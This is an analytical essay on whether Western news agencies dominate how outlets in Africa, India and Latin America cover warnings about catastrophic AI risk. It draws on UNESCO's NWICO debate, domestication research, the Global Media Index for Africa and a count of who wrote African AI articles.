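The raw-material comparison doesn't fit AI warnings, because a resignation in San Francisco both happens in the Center and is turned into news there. The lack of news exchange between Periphery nations is more relevant. A Kenyan editor received Coxon's warning within hours, but would probably have had to search for a story on how Brazilian or Indian officials were responding to the same risk.

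News agencies were central to the version of this view held by Oliver Boyd-Barrett, a British media scholar. In 1977 he defined media imperialism as substantial pressure on one country's media from another country's media interests, without proportionate influence in return. According to the book *Media Imperialism*, he began with three observations: British, French and American dominance of the network of agencies, Hollywood's hold on film and television, and Britain's lasting influence on the Irish media. His definition doesn't require a colonial government or a false story, so an accurate AFP report on Anthropic would contribute to the imbalance if no Nigerian agency had comparable influence on what French people read.

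### The dispute at UNESCO

In 1973 leaders of 75 developing countries called for joint action on mass communication at an Algiers summit of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states outside the American and Soviet alliances. In *MacBride Report as a Culmination of NWICO*, Nordenstreng (2010) dates the shift in power towards the developing world to that summit. He is a Finnish scholar who sided with the developing countries and helped negotiate one of the later agreements. The 1973 oil crisis gave developing countries new bargaining power.

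They took their demand for a "new world information and communication order" to UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. In *From NWICO to global governance of the information society*, Carlsson lists its four aims as democratizing the flow of news between countries, protecting national independence and cultural identity, limiting the power of transnational communications companies, and developing national media. The big agencies were the main target. Carlsson writes that research at the time supported the complaint that news flowed nearly one way, and that the agencies' copy was superficial and focused on events and personalities.

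UNESCO appointed a commission of 16 people under Seán MacBride, an Irish politician and Nobel laureate. In its 1980 report, *Many Voices, One World*, known as *The MacBride Report*, the commission called for "less dependence in communication flows", among other goals. The members agreed that the existing situation was unacceptable, but not on what should replace it. Two of them, the Colombian novelist Gabriel García Márquez and the Chilean diplomat Juan Somavía, disagreed that money and training would be enough. They thought a large Western aid plan would tend to reproduce Western values in the recipient countries.

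Western journalists and editors accepted much of the complaint but attacked the remedy. Lunghi (1981), in *UNESCO's threat to press freedom*, wrote that the debate had confused the imbalance in resources, which he accepted, with the question of whether states should be able to use the media for their own purposes. He pointed out that the governments complaining most loudly about the West's monopoly abroad had a near-monopoly on information at home. Foreign agencies can sometimes print what a local paper dare not. During the 1980 UNESCO conference, for example, Zambia arrested a French agency journalist for reporting a threatened coup, and the report proved accurate.

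In May 1981, 63 delegates from 21 countries met at Talloires in France and urged UNESCO to stop trying to regulate news and offer practical help instead. President Reagan endorsed their declaration in a letter that also recognised developing countries' concerns about imbalance. Nordenstreng objects that most delegates were owners, managers or leading journalists of private media companies. He notes that international organisations of working journalists supported the new order and denied that it meant censorship or licensing. Lunghi makes a strong case against giving governments power over reporters, but that case does not settle whether agency copy omits things that readers outside the West need.

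The United States left UNESCO in 1984 and Britain followed in 1985. Carlsson reports that the Americans cited the new order as one reason, but Nordenstreng thinks the main reason was the Reagan administration's dislike of bodies in which other countries could outvote it. OPEC's influence on the oil market declined, and governments found it hard to campaign against countries they were asking for aid. UNESCO dropped the new order in 1989. A seminar it held in Namibia produced *The Windhoek Declaration* (1991), which promoted an independent and pluralistic African press.

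The dispute had ended for political reasons, without settling the question about agency copy. Looking back from the 2000s, Carlsson found no thorough change in how companies produced and distributed news. She cites Boyd-Barrett's 1997 judgement that the geographical imbalance had become less of a problem than the narrow content, which favoured elites over other people, conflict over stability and events over processes.

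### The mechanism, applied to an extinction warning

The most persuasive version of the dependency view is about incentives and doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. Agencies write first for the customers who bring in most of their money. Global Voices' *African media perpetuating harmful stereotypes about the continent, report finds* describes the international agencies that supply African outlets as having a primarily European audience, and AP has long earned much of its income from American clients. An agency reporting an extinction warning therefore has in mind readers who can vote for the politicians who regulate Anthropic or buy the company's shares, neither of which a reader in Mombasa can easily do.

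The agency then chooses events that its main customers will recognise as news. Coxon's resignation meets most of Galtung and Ruge's conditions, since it happened on a particular day, in the United States, to a named person who predicted the worst possible outcome, the end of humanity. Galtung and Ruge thought an event that is weak on one factor can make up for it on another, so the extreme prediction helps compensate for the lack of a famous person. The slow growth in what AI systems can do suits a daily paper much less well. Galtung and Ruge gave the example of a dam, which goes unreported until it opens.

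But the choice of this story is poor evidence of dependence, because an editor in Lagos with no agency subscription would probably have picked the same event. Most of these factors are supposed to apply in any culture, and people anywhere would want to know that a researcher at a leading AI company thinks its product could kill them.

The agencies' choice of experts and background is better evidence of distortion. For its explainer in September 2026, AFP went to professors in Berkeley and Canberra, and AP's explainer led with the heads of two American companies. Both agencies have reporters in Africa and Latin America who could have called a university there. A reporter on deadline is unlikely to do so because familiar names draw more attention, which is also why Musk and Prince Harry got the headlines when they signed the joint statements.

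Client papers then inherit these choices, as Estado de Minas did with AFP's mistranslation of Hubinger. But the agencies are far from determining everything these papers print. The New Indian Express strengthened AFP's warning in its headline. Galtung and Ruge would have expected this, since they thought everyone along the chain exaggerates, but the exaggeration came from an Indian desk, not the agency.

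The last step is the hardest to see in a published story, because it consists of leaving out questions that local readers might have. In November 2023 Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria were among the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments said that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Kenya was also a founding member of an international network of government AI safety institutes in 2024. A Kenyan reader of the Coxon story might want to know what the government had done since then, whether it had anyone able to test a model, and whether the companies would tell it about a dangerous one. Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024, and a Brazilian reader might ask whether it did anything about loss of control. Readers in both countries would have reason to ask whether their governments would have a say if the United States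 and China agreed to slow AI down, and which local banks, hospitals or power companies relied on the systems described in the story.

An agency that sells one text to dozens of countries can't answer all these questions, but a local desk could do so in two added paragraphs. According to the dependency argument, the desk usually won't add them because the agency story looks finished. That is plausible, but the desk may also lack the time or a reporter who knows the subject. In that case, it would print no more about Kenya even if it had no agency story.

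The omissions also matter less here than they would in a story about trade or war. Most readers first want to know whether the warning is true, and the evidence on that is the same in Nairobi as in California. A reader who gets a fair account of that evidence from AFP has the most important part of the story. The account mainly lacks what the reader's own government and institutions could do about the risk.

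### Africa No Filter's study

Africa No Filter, a non-profit in South Africa that campaigns against stereotypes of the continent, published widely reported figures on African outlets' use of foreign suppliers in *How African Media Covers Africa* (2021). Researchers surveyed 38 editors and analysed content from 60 news outlets in 15 countries in September and October 2020. They also held four focus groups with 25 editors and correspondents. In a review of the report with the same title, Vir (2021) gives the number of outlets as 56.

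Africa No Filter studied how these outlets covered other African countries. About 35% of the stories came from suppliers outside Africa. AFP provided 14%, the BBC 9%, Reuters 4% and Al Jazeera 2%. Of these, only AFP and Reuters are news agencies in the usual sense. Africa No Filter also found that 63% of the outlets had no correspondents in other African countries.

Others have reported some of these numbers differently. Global Voices wrote that 63% of the outlets had no correspondents in Africa at all, which can't be right for newspapers based there. Vir presents the 35% as a share of the stories written by agencies and opinion writers, who together produced 55% of those with an identified author. That would be about 19% of the total, less than AFP and the BBC supplied together, so the 35% almost certainly refers to all the stories.

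Editors blamed a lack of funding, which 92% of those surveyed named as one of their greatest constraints. Half admitted that their articles contained stereotypes about the continent, but those articles include staff work as well as agency copy, so this doesn't show that the agencies introduced the stereotypes. News made up 80% of the coverage and features 8%. The sample also covered a short and unusual period in the first year of the pandemic, with several elections and the #EndSARS protests against police brutality in Nigeria, which got more coverage than anything else. The outlets did not always identify authors, so the true foreign share could be higher if some agency copy was uncredited.

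Africa No Filter exists to change how the media portray Africa, so it had a view before it began its research. The funders Vir lists for it are all American or British, and García Márquez and Somavía distrusted that kind of arrangement. In response to the editors' complaint about money, Africa No Filter launched bird, a news agency that gives its stories away. The Reuters Institute's *How African news agency Bird is breaking negative stereotypes about the continent* put the number of bird's partner outlets at about 100.

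The study shows that many African outlets relied on a few foreign suppliers even for news about their neighbours, and that cost was a large part of the reason. Outlets that could not afford a reporter in the next country are unlikely to have one in San Francisco to cover AI. The study can't show what share of stories about AI catastrophe comes from agencies. That share could be higher than 35%, because the events happen further away, or lower, because a reporter in Abuja can read a researcher's posts on X as easily as one in Paris can. The study's sponsors chose the subject because they were worried about dependence, but roughly two-thirds of the stories had sources in Africa.

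### What the view predicts

If the dependency view is right about this subject, agency copy, syndicated articles and desk rewrites should make up most of the coverage of catastrophic AI risk. Their share should be larger than in AI news generally, where a new data centre or a school's ban on chatbots gives reporters something local to cover. It should be larger still at outlets with small newsrooms. If staff reporters write most of the stories without following an agency's text, that would be evidence against the view.

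Framing is harder to test, because two versions of the theory predict different things. If the frame comes from the agencies' text, stories that local reporters write themselves should present the risk differently, with more on what the government at home could do. If Galtung was right that journalists learn to see with Center eyes, those stories will look much like AFP's. Counting both results as confirmation would make the theory impossible to disprove, a concern raised in *International News*.

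If this view is right, the people quoted should be mostly American and British, even in explainers. The stories of September 2026 fit this, though they are not a representative sample. A better test would be whether the same papers quote local experts on AI and jobs. If they do, dependence on the agencies could still explain why they rarely quote local experts on extinction, but another possible reason is that few people in Accra or Bogotá specialise in that risk.

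This view supports two conflicting predictions about readers. If the agencies set the agenda, people who read their copy should worry about extinction from AI roughly as much as Americans do. If the copy leaves out everything local, they should see extinction as a foreign concern, a dispute among rich, distant companies. Mboya's complaint about other people's "problems and anxieties" fits both predictions. Researchers can't tell which is right by counting stories, because both predictions are about what readers think.

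## The view that agencies widen access and local editors adapt the copy

People who reject the dependency view give two answers to it. The first is that a reader in Lagos or Lima is better off with an agency's account of a warning than with a worse account or none. The second is that local editors choose which stories to run and then retitle, cut, extend and translate them. Someone can accept either answer and reject the other, since an editor who prints AFP copy word for word adapts nothing but may still help readers.

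### The case for access

The argument for access starts from the fact that Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone covered people in Kano as much as people in California. An editor can reasonably decide that local readers have no stake in most foreign stories, but an editor who takes the estimate seriously can't say that about this one. Even an editor who thinks the estimate is nonsense has a story, because senior people at the companies believe it. Readers also can't press their government to act on a danger they have never heard of.

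Few newsrooms outside the United States and Britain could do their own reporting on the AI laboratories, because of the same cost and distance that lead them to subscribe to agencies. Many also find AI hard to cover. *AI in the media Kenya and South Africa* (2026), from DW Akademie, the training arm of the German broadcaster DW, describes AI as an underexplored and often misunderstood topic for journalists in the two countries. Reporters there told the researchers that editors often resist AI and technology stories. An agency story avoids some of that resistance because an editor can publish it in a few minutes, while a story proposed by a reporter may cost a week's salary.

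Without agencies, many readers would still have heard of Coxon's resignation, but through reposts, screenshots and hurried rewrites. AFP's English story included Hubinger's view that current models pose little risk, which a repost of Coxon's words leaves out. Without agencies, readers would be more likely to hear nothing about smaller events, such as a worrying test result or a parliamentary hearing, which don't spread by themselves. If so, agencies widen access most for the stories that attract the least attention.

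The claim that readers would otherwise get rumour is plausible but hard to test, because newspapers rarely give up agencies altogether. Gannett, one of the American groups that stopped taking AP's news in 2024, switched to Reuters, so studying its papers would show only the effect of changing agencies.

An older case comes from Kenya, where violence after the disputed presidential election of December 2007 killed more than 1,200 people and the government banned local stations from broadcasting live. International coverage then became a crucial source of information for Kenyans themselves, according to the media researcher Mel Bunce in *‘This Place Used to be a White British Boys’ Club’* (2010). The paper also records the complaint of many Kenyans that this coverage exaggerated the violence and explained it as tribal hatred. Anyone who defends agencies on grounds of access has to accept that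 the foreign suppliers gave Kenyans news their own government was restricting, and that some of that news was bad.

### The agencies' local reporters

By 2010, many agency reporters in East Africa were local, though proponents of the dependency view tend to picture them as Westerners describing other people's countries. *International news and the image of Africa* (Bunce, 2014) draws on interviews with 51 correspondents in Sudan, Uganda and Kenya between 2007 and 2011. Reuters had 16 stringers (freelancers paid by the story) writing text in the region, and 13 of them came from the country they covered. At AFP, 11 of 13 text journalists did. Africans made up about half the staff of the main international bureaus in Nairobi.

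These reporters changed some of what the agencies published. Andrew Cawthorne, the English head of the Reuters bureau, told Bunce about a Somali stringer who kept proposing stories about one sheikh replacing another in a town. He would tell her the world wasn't interested, and she would explain that the new sheikh was closer to the government or might bring in a different version of Sharia law. He would then start to see the point. Cawthorne called the arrangement a "happy symbiosis".

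Local journalists had little say when Reuters had to make quick decisions about covering the election violence. Bunce spent eight weeks in the bureau in 2009 and asked its journalists about that coverage. Kenyans were the largest group on the staff, but the bureau chief, his deputy and a senior correspondent were British. Cawthorne, one of the experienced foreign correspondents who dominated these decisions, remembered having seconds to decide whether a burning church with people inside it carried "echoes of Rwanda". The Kenyans said little at the time, though it later emerged that they had a great deal to say. Bunce doubts that the general frame would have changed if they had spoken up sooner. The foreign correspondents knew the politics well enough. The Kenyans wanted the fighting to end and thought journalists should avoid inflaming it, which conflicted with the agency's idea of hard news.

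Helen Nyambura-Mwaura, the bureau's senior economics correspondent, had waited seven years for a salaried post. When Bunce asked whether the coverage would change if she were in charge, she said no, because "we've still got to feed London". Most of the agency's clients were in the West, and since its merger with Thomson in 2008 it had given more attention to clients in finance. If she was right, the clients influenced the coverage more than the journalist's nationality did, which weakens the hope that local hiring will rid the agencies of a Western outlook.

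All of this concerns news sent out of Africa more than 15 years ago. A warning from an AI laboratory comes into Africa from abroad, and the Nairobi bureau has no part in it unless an editor asks for a Kenyan reaction. Its reporters would be good at getting one because they have the contacts and the languages, but employing them doesn't ensure that anyone asks. Reuters' story on the 2023 open letter had a reporter in Bengaluru, but its headline was about Musk.

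### The Global Media Index for Africa

A newspaper that can't send its own reporter has to choose among outside suppliers, so it matters how news agencies compare with the others. The best-known comparison is the University of Cape Town's *Global Media Index for Africa* (2024), which scored 20 international outlets on their coverage of the continent, using more than 1,000 online articles. The articles appeared between June and December 2022, according to *The Guardian, AFP, Al Jazeera, and Reuters top global media index* (2024), the launch statement from Africa No Filter, one of the index's two sponsors.

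*Africa still stereotyped by top global media* (Onyango 2024) gives The Guardian the highest score, 63%. AFP and Al Jazeera scored 61%, Reuters 60% and AP 57%. The researchers classed anything from 50 to 79 as "medium". The New York Times scored 51% and The Wall Street Journal 48%. Folha de S.Paulo and Mint reprint articles from papers including these two, so on this measure an editor who buys from AFP has a better supplier than one who buys from the Journal.

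Each outlet's score is the average of four indicators: the range of topics, the range of people quoted, the number of African countries covered, and depth, which combines balance, context, framing and the avoidance of stereotypes. Nearly all the outlets did well on depth, so the ranking depends a good deal on breadth, which makes the gap less impressive. AFP came first for countries with 56%, or about 31 of the 55 states that the African Union recognises. An agency with a reporter in most capitals will usually score highest on that measure, whatever the quality of each story. The University of Cape Town team also cautioned that they had scored only the surface of the articles, and that a closer reading might find some of the apparent balance to be "a veneer".

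The index's published average of 52.55 is also wrong. Onyango and the index together give scores for 19 of the 20 outlets, and those 19 scores already add up to more than the total for 20 outlets with that average. The missing score is the Financial Times'. If it was 51, the average would be 55.25, so someone may have swapped two digits. The error doesn't affect the ranking.

The index is only indirect evidence about AI warnings. An AFP story about a resignation in San Francisco would not have been in the sample, and nobody checked what African papers did with the agencies' text. Its most relevant finding is probably that the 20 outlets paid little attention to technology and innovation in Africa. If agencies seldom write about African technology, their reporters will know few African AI specialists to call when a story about AI and human extinction breaks.

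Onyango's article is itself agency copy. The Kenyan daily The Star took it from bird, the free agency that Africa No Filter launched. Onyango names Africa No Filter as a backer of the index but doesn't mention its connection with bird. The omission is minor, but the connection shows that an African agency has sponsors too.

### Other suppliers

Governments in the developing world have been trying to build alternatives to the Western agencies for half a century. The Non-Aligned News Agencies Pool began work in 1975, while the dispute at UNESCO was still growing. Member agencies, most of them government-owned, sent stories to Yugoslavia's state agency, Tanjug, which redistributed them to the rest. The pool had 26 members within a year. Tanjug led it and paid for much of it, and the pool faded away in the mid-1990s, after Yugoslavia broke up. A successor, the NAM News Network, has depended similarly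 on Malaysia, whose national agency runs it with government money.

African states founded the Pan-African News Agency in 1979, and it opened in Dakar four years later. It took much of its copy from national state agencies. Member governments were supposed to fund it, but many paid late or not at all. In the 1990s UNESCO helped relaunch it as a company open to private investors. Editors who used the agency to escape Western priorities received what ministries of information wanted to publish, as Western critics of the UNESCO plans had warned.

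Inter Press Service avoided that problem. Journalists founded it as a cooperative in Rome in 1964, and it specialises in features and analysis about development, mostly by writers from the countries concerned. It covers slow processes that daily agencies neglect, so it would suit an article on whether Kenya can test an AI model. It has relied heavily on grants from UN agencies, European governments and foundations, so its subjects partly depend on what donors will fund. It was also never large enough to replace AFP for major breaking news.

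Xinhua, China's state agency, is the only one of these with anything like the reach of the Western three. It has offered news to African outlets cheaply or free, and in 2019 it signed a content-sharing agreement with the News Agency of Nigeria, which the Nigerian government had set up in the 1970s partly to counter negative stories about the country. In the Global Media Index, Xinhua had the highest score for avoiding stereotypes, at 97%, but its overall score of 55% was lower than those of AFP and Reuters.

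Xinhua may not be a separate source for news from the United States. *International News and Global Integration*, by Curran, Esser and colleagues, compared how media in five countries covered three political events in 2012. It found that Xinhua was among the organisations that drew heavily on Reuters and AP for the American presidential election. The Chinese news site People.com ran 17 stories on that election over three days and attributed only one to its own correspondent in America. Xinhua may well do more of its own reporting now, but a Nigerian paper that switched to it in 2012 would still have been reading some of the same Western agency material, after a Chinese editor had also worked on it.

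The problem is different on subjects that matter to the Chinese government. When the Communist Party chose its new leadership that November, two leading Chinese websites carried 180 news stories about the congress over three days. Curran and colleagues found only one critical item in their whole Chinese sample, which included television. AI also matters to the government, because China competes with the United States to develop it. A state agency in Beijing has reasons to report in full what American companies admit about the dangers of AI, and fewer reasons to question Chinese companies about them.

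A supplier with different funding can produce different journalism, though. Qatar funds Al Jazeera, so the channel doesn't need to make a profit. Malcolm Webb, a British reporter in Uganda, told Bunce that Al Jazeera would cover an election in Burundi because it was an election, even if commercial outlets saw no audience for it. He said that at AFP he might have tried to make a story quirky or headline-grabbing, whereas Al Jazeera wanted something serious about people. This is fairly good evidence that the employer makes a difference, because the same reporter was comparing how he would write for each, although he was working for Al Jazeera at the time.

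So changing supplier mostly replaces dependence on Western customers with dependence on Belgrade, Beijing, Doha or a foundation's grants officer. Adding a supplier is more useful than replacing one. An editor who can compare AFP's account with Xinhua's and a feature from Inter Press Service depends less on any one of them. But all three would probably base their coverage of an AI warning on the same post on X, and whichever agency an editor uses, the people who know what happens inside Anthropic are in San Francisco.

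### How editors adapt foreign news

The other answer to the dependency view accepts that the copy comes from abroad but holds that local editors shape its meaning. Michael Gurevitch, Mark Levy and Itzhak Roeh brought the term "domestication" into the study of newsrooms in 1991, in research on international television news in Europe. They wanted to counter the idea that global supply makes news the same everywhere. *Localizing the global* (Clausen, 2004) quotes their definition, in which media present distant events in ways that make them "comprehensible, appealing and relevant to domestic audiences" and give those events meanings that suit the culture and dominant ideology of their own society.

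Gurevitch, Levy and Roeh also argued that nobody will judge an event newsworthy unless it fits a story that journalists and audiences already know. Most readers have no such story about an AI that escapes human control, so an editor has to borrow one. The editor could frame an AFP text like a film about killer robots, with the machine as the villain. The same text could also fit the familiar story of a foreign company that keeps the profits and leaves other people with the damage, in which case the blame falls on the machine's owners.

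Editors can adapt agency copy a lot without writing much. They first choose which stories to run, and this is the hardest change to see because a paper leaves no trace of the agency stories it ignored. An editor who runs three agency stories on AI and jobs and none on extinction has set a different agenda from the one in the feed. A headline can turn an accusation against companies into a prediction of death, as The New Indian Express' did, and a translation can drop the mention of extinction from the sentence, as AFP's Portuguese text did. Adding material can change what a story is about more than any of these, and it is the only change that requires reporting.

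Lisbeth Clausen, a Danish researcher, studied how this works inside newsrooms. She interviewed 40 news producers and media experts in Japan, observed the public broadcaster NHK and the commercial station TV Asahi in 1997, and compared Japanese and Danish television coverage of the 1995 UN conference on women in Beijing. The programmes had similar opening sequences, and both countries' broadcasters used reporters on location. But the Danish coverage concentrated on bad conditions at the conference and on China's failings, and didn't relate the conference's themes to life in Denmark. NHK explained step by step how the Japanese government would carry out the conference's programme for equality. TV Asahi used the theme of peace to attack the government's treatment of the "comfort women", whom the Japanese army had forced into sexual slavery during the Second World War.

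The difference between the two Japanese stations matters as much as the difference between the countries. Both covered the same event for the same national audience, but one described government policy while the other condemned it. Clausen found that producers constantly had to justify foreign stories by their appeal to viewers, and that managers attributed this to business needs rather than to protecting national identity.

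Clausen's evidence is much weaker for a newspaper that can only edit what an agency sends. The Danish stations mostly used their own pictures, and the Japanese ones had correspondents around the world. Clausen writes that the ability to domesticate news depends to a great extent on money, and she chose Japan partly because its broadcasters had so much of it. This weakens domestication as an answer to the dependency view, because the outlets that rely most on agencies are the least able to send a reporter or commission extra material. They can still change a headline, which costs nothing, so poorer newsrooms probably change how alarming a warning sounds more often than what it is about.

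Journalists' idea of their job may matter as well as their budget. Bunce cites surveys and studies from Tanzania, Uganda, Ethiopia and Ghana in which journalists valued explaining government policy to citizens and supporting development, alongside or ahead of detachment. During the Kenyan violence, the main local media refused to name the ethnic groups that were fighting. Editors with those values might add a paragraph on national AI policy to an agency story, or decide that a headline about everyone dying would not help readers.

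### When a local angle changes little

Curran and colleagues present the most serious challenge to this reply. They accept that domestication happens, and they cite a well-known study in which different countries' media framed Britain's 1997 handover of Hong Kong in very different ways. But they point out that researchers use the word both for making a foreign story relevant to readers at home and for making it reflect the nation's own interests and identity. An outlet can do a great deal to make stories relevant to its readers without making them reflect national interests or identity at all.

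Their clearest example is the Greek election of June 2012, in which Syriza, a left-wing party opposed to spending cuts, came close to winning. The researchers read the coverage on leading television channels and news websites in China, Japan, Germany, Britain and the United States. Nearly all of it warned that a Syriza victory could set off an economic crisis. British viewers learned that their banks had lent money to Greece, German viewers learned that taxpayers wanted their loans back, and Japanese viewers learned that trouble in the euro was pushing up the yen. These were proper local angles, and they all gave viewers more reason to reach the same conclusion. Only Shanghai's Oriental TV departed from that conclusion, for one day.

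The agencies were part of the reason, but Curran and colleagues give more weight in the Greek case to the heads of government, central bankers and market analysts who were all warning that the whole world economy was in danger. Their warnings had already made the story relevant everywhere, which the researchers call "meta-domestication".

An extinction warning is already relevant to readers in Lagos and Delhi because it applies to everyone. Vanguard made that explicit in a feature on how safe Nigerians are. The feature is plainly domestication in the looser sense, but a borderline case in the stricter one. It kept the danger and the people describing it from the Western stories, but its passage on regulation gave Nigerian institutions a role in responding.

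Curran and colleagues studied only three events in five of the world's largest economies, and relied on their own reading of the coverage rather than counts. The third event went against the general pattern. Chinese media celebrated the party congress, while media in the other four countries were critical but ambivalent. Coverage seems to diverge most when a country's own politics are at stake. Few governments in Africa or Latin America have had that kind of stake in whether AI could kill everyone, so local papers have had little reason to frame the issue in their own way.

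### AI on X in five African countries

The most recent evidence on adaptation comes from a 2026 study published by DW, in which the research group SimPPL analysed discussion of AI on X in five African countries from July to December 2025. Media organisations made up 17% of the accounts and wrote 54% of the posts. The average media account posted between five and six times as often as the average non-media account.

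SimPPL concluded that people in these countries adapt global narratives about AI to local priorities, and that newsrooms mainly relay information. Defenders of domestication can cite the first finding, since it suggests that a story's meaning changes when it arrives. Supporters of the dependency view can cite the second along with the 54% figure, because if the busiest participants mostly pass information on, whoever supplies it has a large influence on the conversation.

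The two findings are compatible if newsrooms pass on stories much as they receive them, and officials, entrepreneurs and ordinary users then argue about what the stories mean for jobs or schools at home. A study of newspapers alone would miss this adaptation because it happens after publication. This would support the dependency view's account of newspapers but undermine its account of readers, who would be reinterpreting the stories.

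"Relaying" may also be partly an effect of the platform. News organisations use X largely to advertise their articles, so a typical post is a headline and a link, and a feature with six local interviews can look much like AFP copy. A relayed story can also be domestic, such as a press release from a ministry in the newsroom's own country.

SimPPL studied only English posts on X, which leaves out Facebook, WhatsApp, radio and everything written in Swahili, Hausa, Amharic, Arabic or French. English posts on X come disproportionately from educated people in cities, and adaptation is likely to be most common in the languages SimPPL left out. The share of posts is also a poor measure of influence, because a newsroom can post fifty times a day to very few readers. The study covered AI in general, so it can't show whether people adapt a warning of extinction as readily as they adapt news about jobs.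 It also ended more than eight months before Coxon resigned.

### What each reply predicts

If the access argument is right, papers with agency subscriptions should report AI warnings sooner, more often and with fewer mistakes than similar papers without them. The difference should be greatest for minor events. Agency copy should also keep more qualifications, such as Hubinger's remark about current models, than desk rewrites do. If papers without subscriptions carry the same warnings just as quickly and accurately by using X and Western websites, then agencies contribute much less to access than their defenders think. The argument doesn't cover framing, since AFP's copy could have a thoroughly American frame and still be the best account a reader in Kampala can get.

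Domestication theory makes the bolder prediction that papers starting from the same agency text should end up with different stories, and that the differences should follow local concerns. For the evidence to support this, Indian papers would have to resemble each other more than they resemble Brazilian ones, or papers that support the government would have to treat the same warning differently from papers that oppose it, as NHK and TV Asahi differed over the women's conference. Varied headlines and mistranslations are not enough, because editors everywhere sharpen headlines and mistranslations are accidents. If Clausen is right about money, the richest newsrooms should show the largest differences. If papers everywhere add local angles but keep the same danger, culprits and remedy, the coverage will look like that of the Greek election.

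The theory also implies that people who get their AI news from papers that adapt it heavily should be more likely to think of extinction as a problem for their own country than people whose papers print agency copy unchanged.

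## How much of the coverage is agency or reprinted copy

*AI Hype Through an African Lens* (Nkoala, Matsilele and colleagues, 2025) recorded who wrote 724 online articles about AI from 26 African countries. AFP wrote 15% of them and Reuters 6%, so the two agencies supplied about a fifth. This is the best count to start from, though it covers AI news in general, and only in Africa. On the dependency view, agencies and foreign papers wrote most of what readers in India, Africa and Latin America see about catastrophic AI risk. A fifth is a lot for two companies, but well short of most.

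The figure depends heavily on which countries the articles came from, and on whether outlets credited the agencies whose text they used.

### The African study

The four researchers, three at South African universities and one in Birmingham, searched an archive run by Code for Africa, a network of data journalism groups. The search returned 44,572 links to articles published between June 2022 and December 2023. The researchers kept the 7,699 articles with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the headline.

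Outlets in South Africa and Nigeria had published 73% of those articles. To keep the two countries from dominating the sample, the researchers sampled randomly from the countries with the most articles and took every article from the others. This gave them 948 articles, of which 224 had dead links or text they could not open, leaving 724.

The paper reports taking 100 articles from each of the six largest countries, but its country counts show 100 only for South Africa and Nigeria. Ghana had 89, Libya 85 and Kenya 80, while Uganda had 146, the most of any country.

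Nkoala and colleagues broke the authorship down in two ways, by individual supplier and by type of author.

| Supplier | Share | Type of author | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFP | 15% | African journalists, news entities and content creators | 29% |
| Research Snipers, a technology news site | 13% | Western-based news entities | 21% |
| Press releases | 9% | Asian-based news entities | 12% |
| Reuters | 6% | Various, including lawyers and politicians | 9% |
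| BBC | 2% | Western journalists | 5% |
| CNN | 1% | Researchers | 4% |
| | | African-based news entities | 4% |

The 21% for Western news entities can't safely be read as the combined share of AFP (15%) and Reuters (6%), even though the two add up to exactly that. The BBC and CNN are Western news entities too, and including them brings the total to 24%. Rounding can't explain the gap, because even the lowest values that round to those four figures add up to 22%. Nkoala and colleagues don't describe the 21% as a sum in their paper or in their summary for general readers, allAfrica's *Hype and Western Values Are Shaping AI Reporting in Africa*, although the summary gives the two agencies' shares in the sentence after the 21%.

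Research Snipers doesn't fit either, because its 13% share is too large for the Asian category and it can't be in the Western one alongside AFP and Reuters. The researchers probably sorted the articles differently for the two breakdowns. Their shares for sections of the publications, such as technology and business, add up to 119%, so they may also have counted some articles twice. The individual figures for AFP and Reuters are a safer measure of agency copy than the Western category.

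In the published figures, Western news entities and journalists wrote 26% of the articles, while African journalists, news entities and content creators wrote 29%. The abstract's claim that Western authors dominate the coverage would be true only if some of the press releases or the technology site also counted as Western.

AFP and Reuters are also not the only agencies. Nkoala and colleagues give no figure for AP and don't name the Asian news entities, which could include Xinhua. They would presumably have counted any stories from the News Agency of Nigeria as African. Agencies of all kinds therefore probably supplied more than 21% of the sample.

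### Why a fifth of the sample is not a fifth of the news

The sample has a different mix of countries from the news itself because it takes similar numbers of articles from large and small countries, which is a sensible way to include them all. South Africa and Nigeria accounted for 73% of the filtered articles but about 21% of the sample, while Mali accounted for less than 1% of the articles but more than 7% of the sample.

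To illustrate how much this can matter with invented numbers, suppose agencies wrote 15% of AI articles in South Africa and Nigeria and 23% in the other 24 countries.

| | South Africa and Nigeria | Other 24 countries | Overall agency share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency share (invented) | 15% | 23% | |
| Weight in the sample of 948 | 21% | 79% | about 21% |
| Weight among all 7,699 articles | 73% | 27% | about 17% |

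If agencies wrote 15% of the articles in the two big countries and 23% elsewhere, the sample would show about 21% (0.21 × 15 + 0.79 × 23), but the true figure would be 17.2% (0.73 × 15 + 0.27 × 23). The correction could also raise the figure. If agencies wrote 27% of the articles in the two big countries and 19% elsewhere, the sample would again show about 21%, but the true figure would be 25%.

The sample has no breakdown of authors by country, so the true share could be as low as about 7%, if South Africa and Nigeria used no agency copy, or as high as about 72%, if they used almost nothing else and the other countries used none. Both extremes are very unlikely, and a figure near a fifth is a reasonable guess. A lower share in South Africa and Nigeria seems more plausible than a higher one, because larger newsrooms can better afford a technology reporter, although large websites also have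 room for a lot of agency copy.

Small outlets can also distort the totals for individual suppliers. Research Snipers' 13% is about 94 articles. Nkoala and colleagues give the example of a piece on AI in property valuation in the Tripoli Post, a Libyan site. If one or two small sites took Research Snipers' articles in bulk, it would look like a major supplier to the whole continent.

The study also has no category for catastrophic risk, although the period included both 2023 statements. Some of the 724 articles were clearly about such warnings. On 30 March 2023 the Ghanaian site Yen ran an AFP story in which critics described the open letter signed by Musk as a "hot mess" of hype. Articles from Zambia and Uganda on 2 May 2023 mention AI's "growing dangers" and call it "quite scary". They were probably about Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak about the risks. Nobody has published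 a count of how many of the 724 articles were about such warnings, or how many of those came from agencies.

The headline filter would also have excluded some stories of this kind before anyone looked at their authors, such as those with "ChatGPT" or "superintelligence" in the headline but not "AI".

### What credit lines miss

Nkoala and colleagues identified articles' origins by their bylines, so AFP text that an outlet ran under its own reporter's name would have counted as African. In India, The Pioneer similarly credited near-copies of PTI's text to its own news service.

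In 2006, British newspapers printed agency copy without credit so often that their credit lines were almost useless for measuring it. Cardiff University researchers searched for the agency reports, press releases and other coverage behind 2,207 domestic news stories from five national newspapers (Lewis, Williams and Franklin, 2008, *A compromised Fourth Estate?*). Only about 1% of the stories named an agency, but 30% repeated agency or other outside copy almost directly, and another 19% relied mainly on it.

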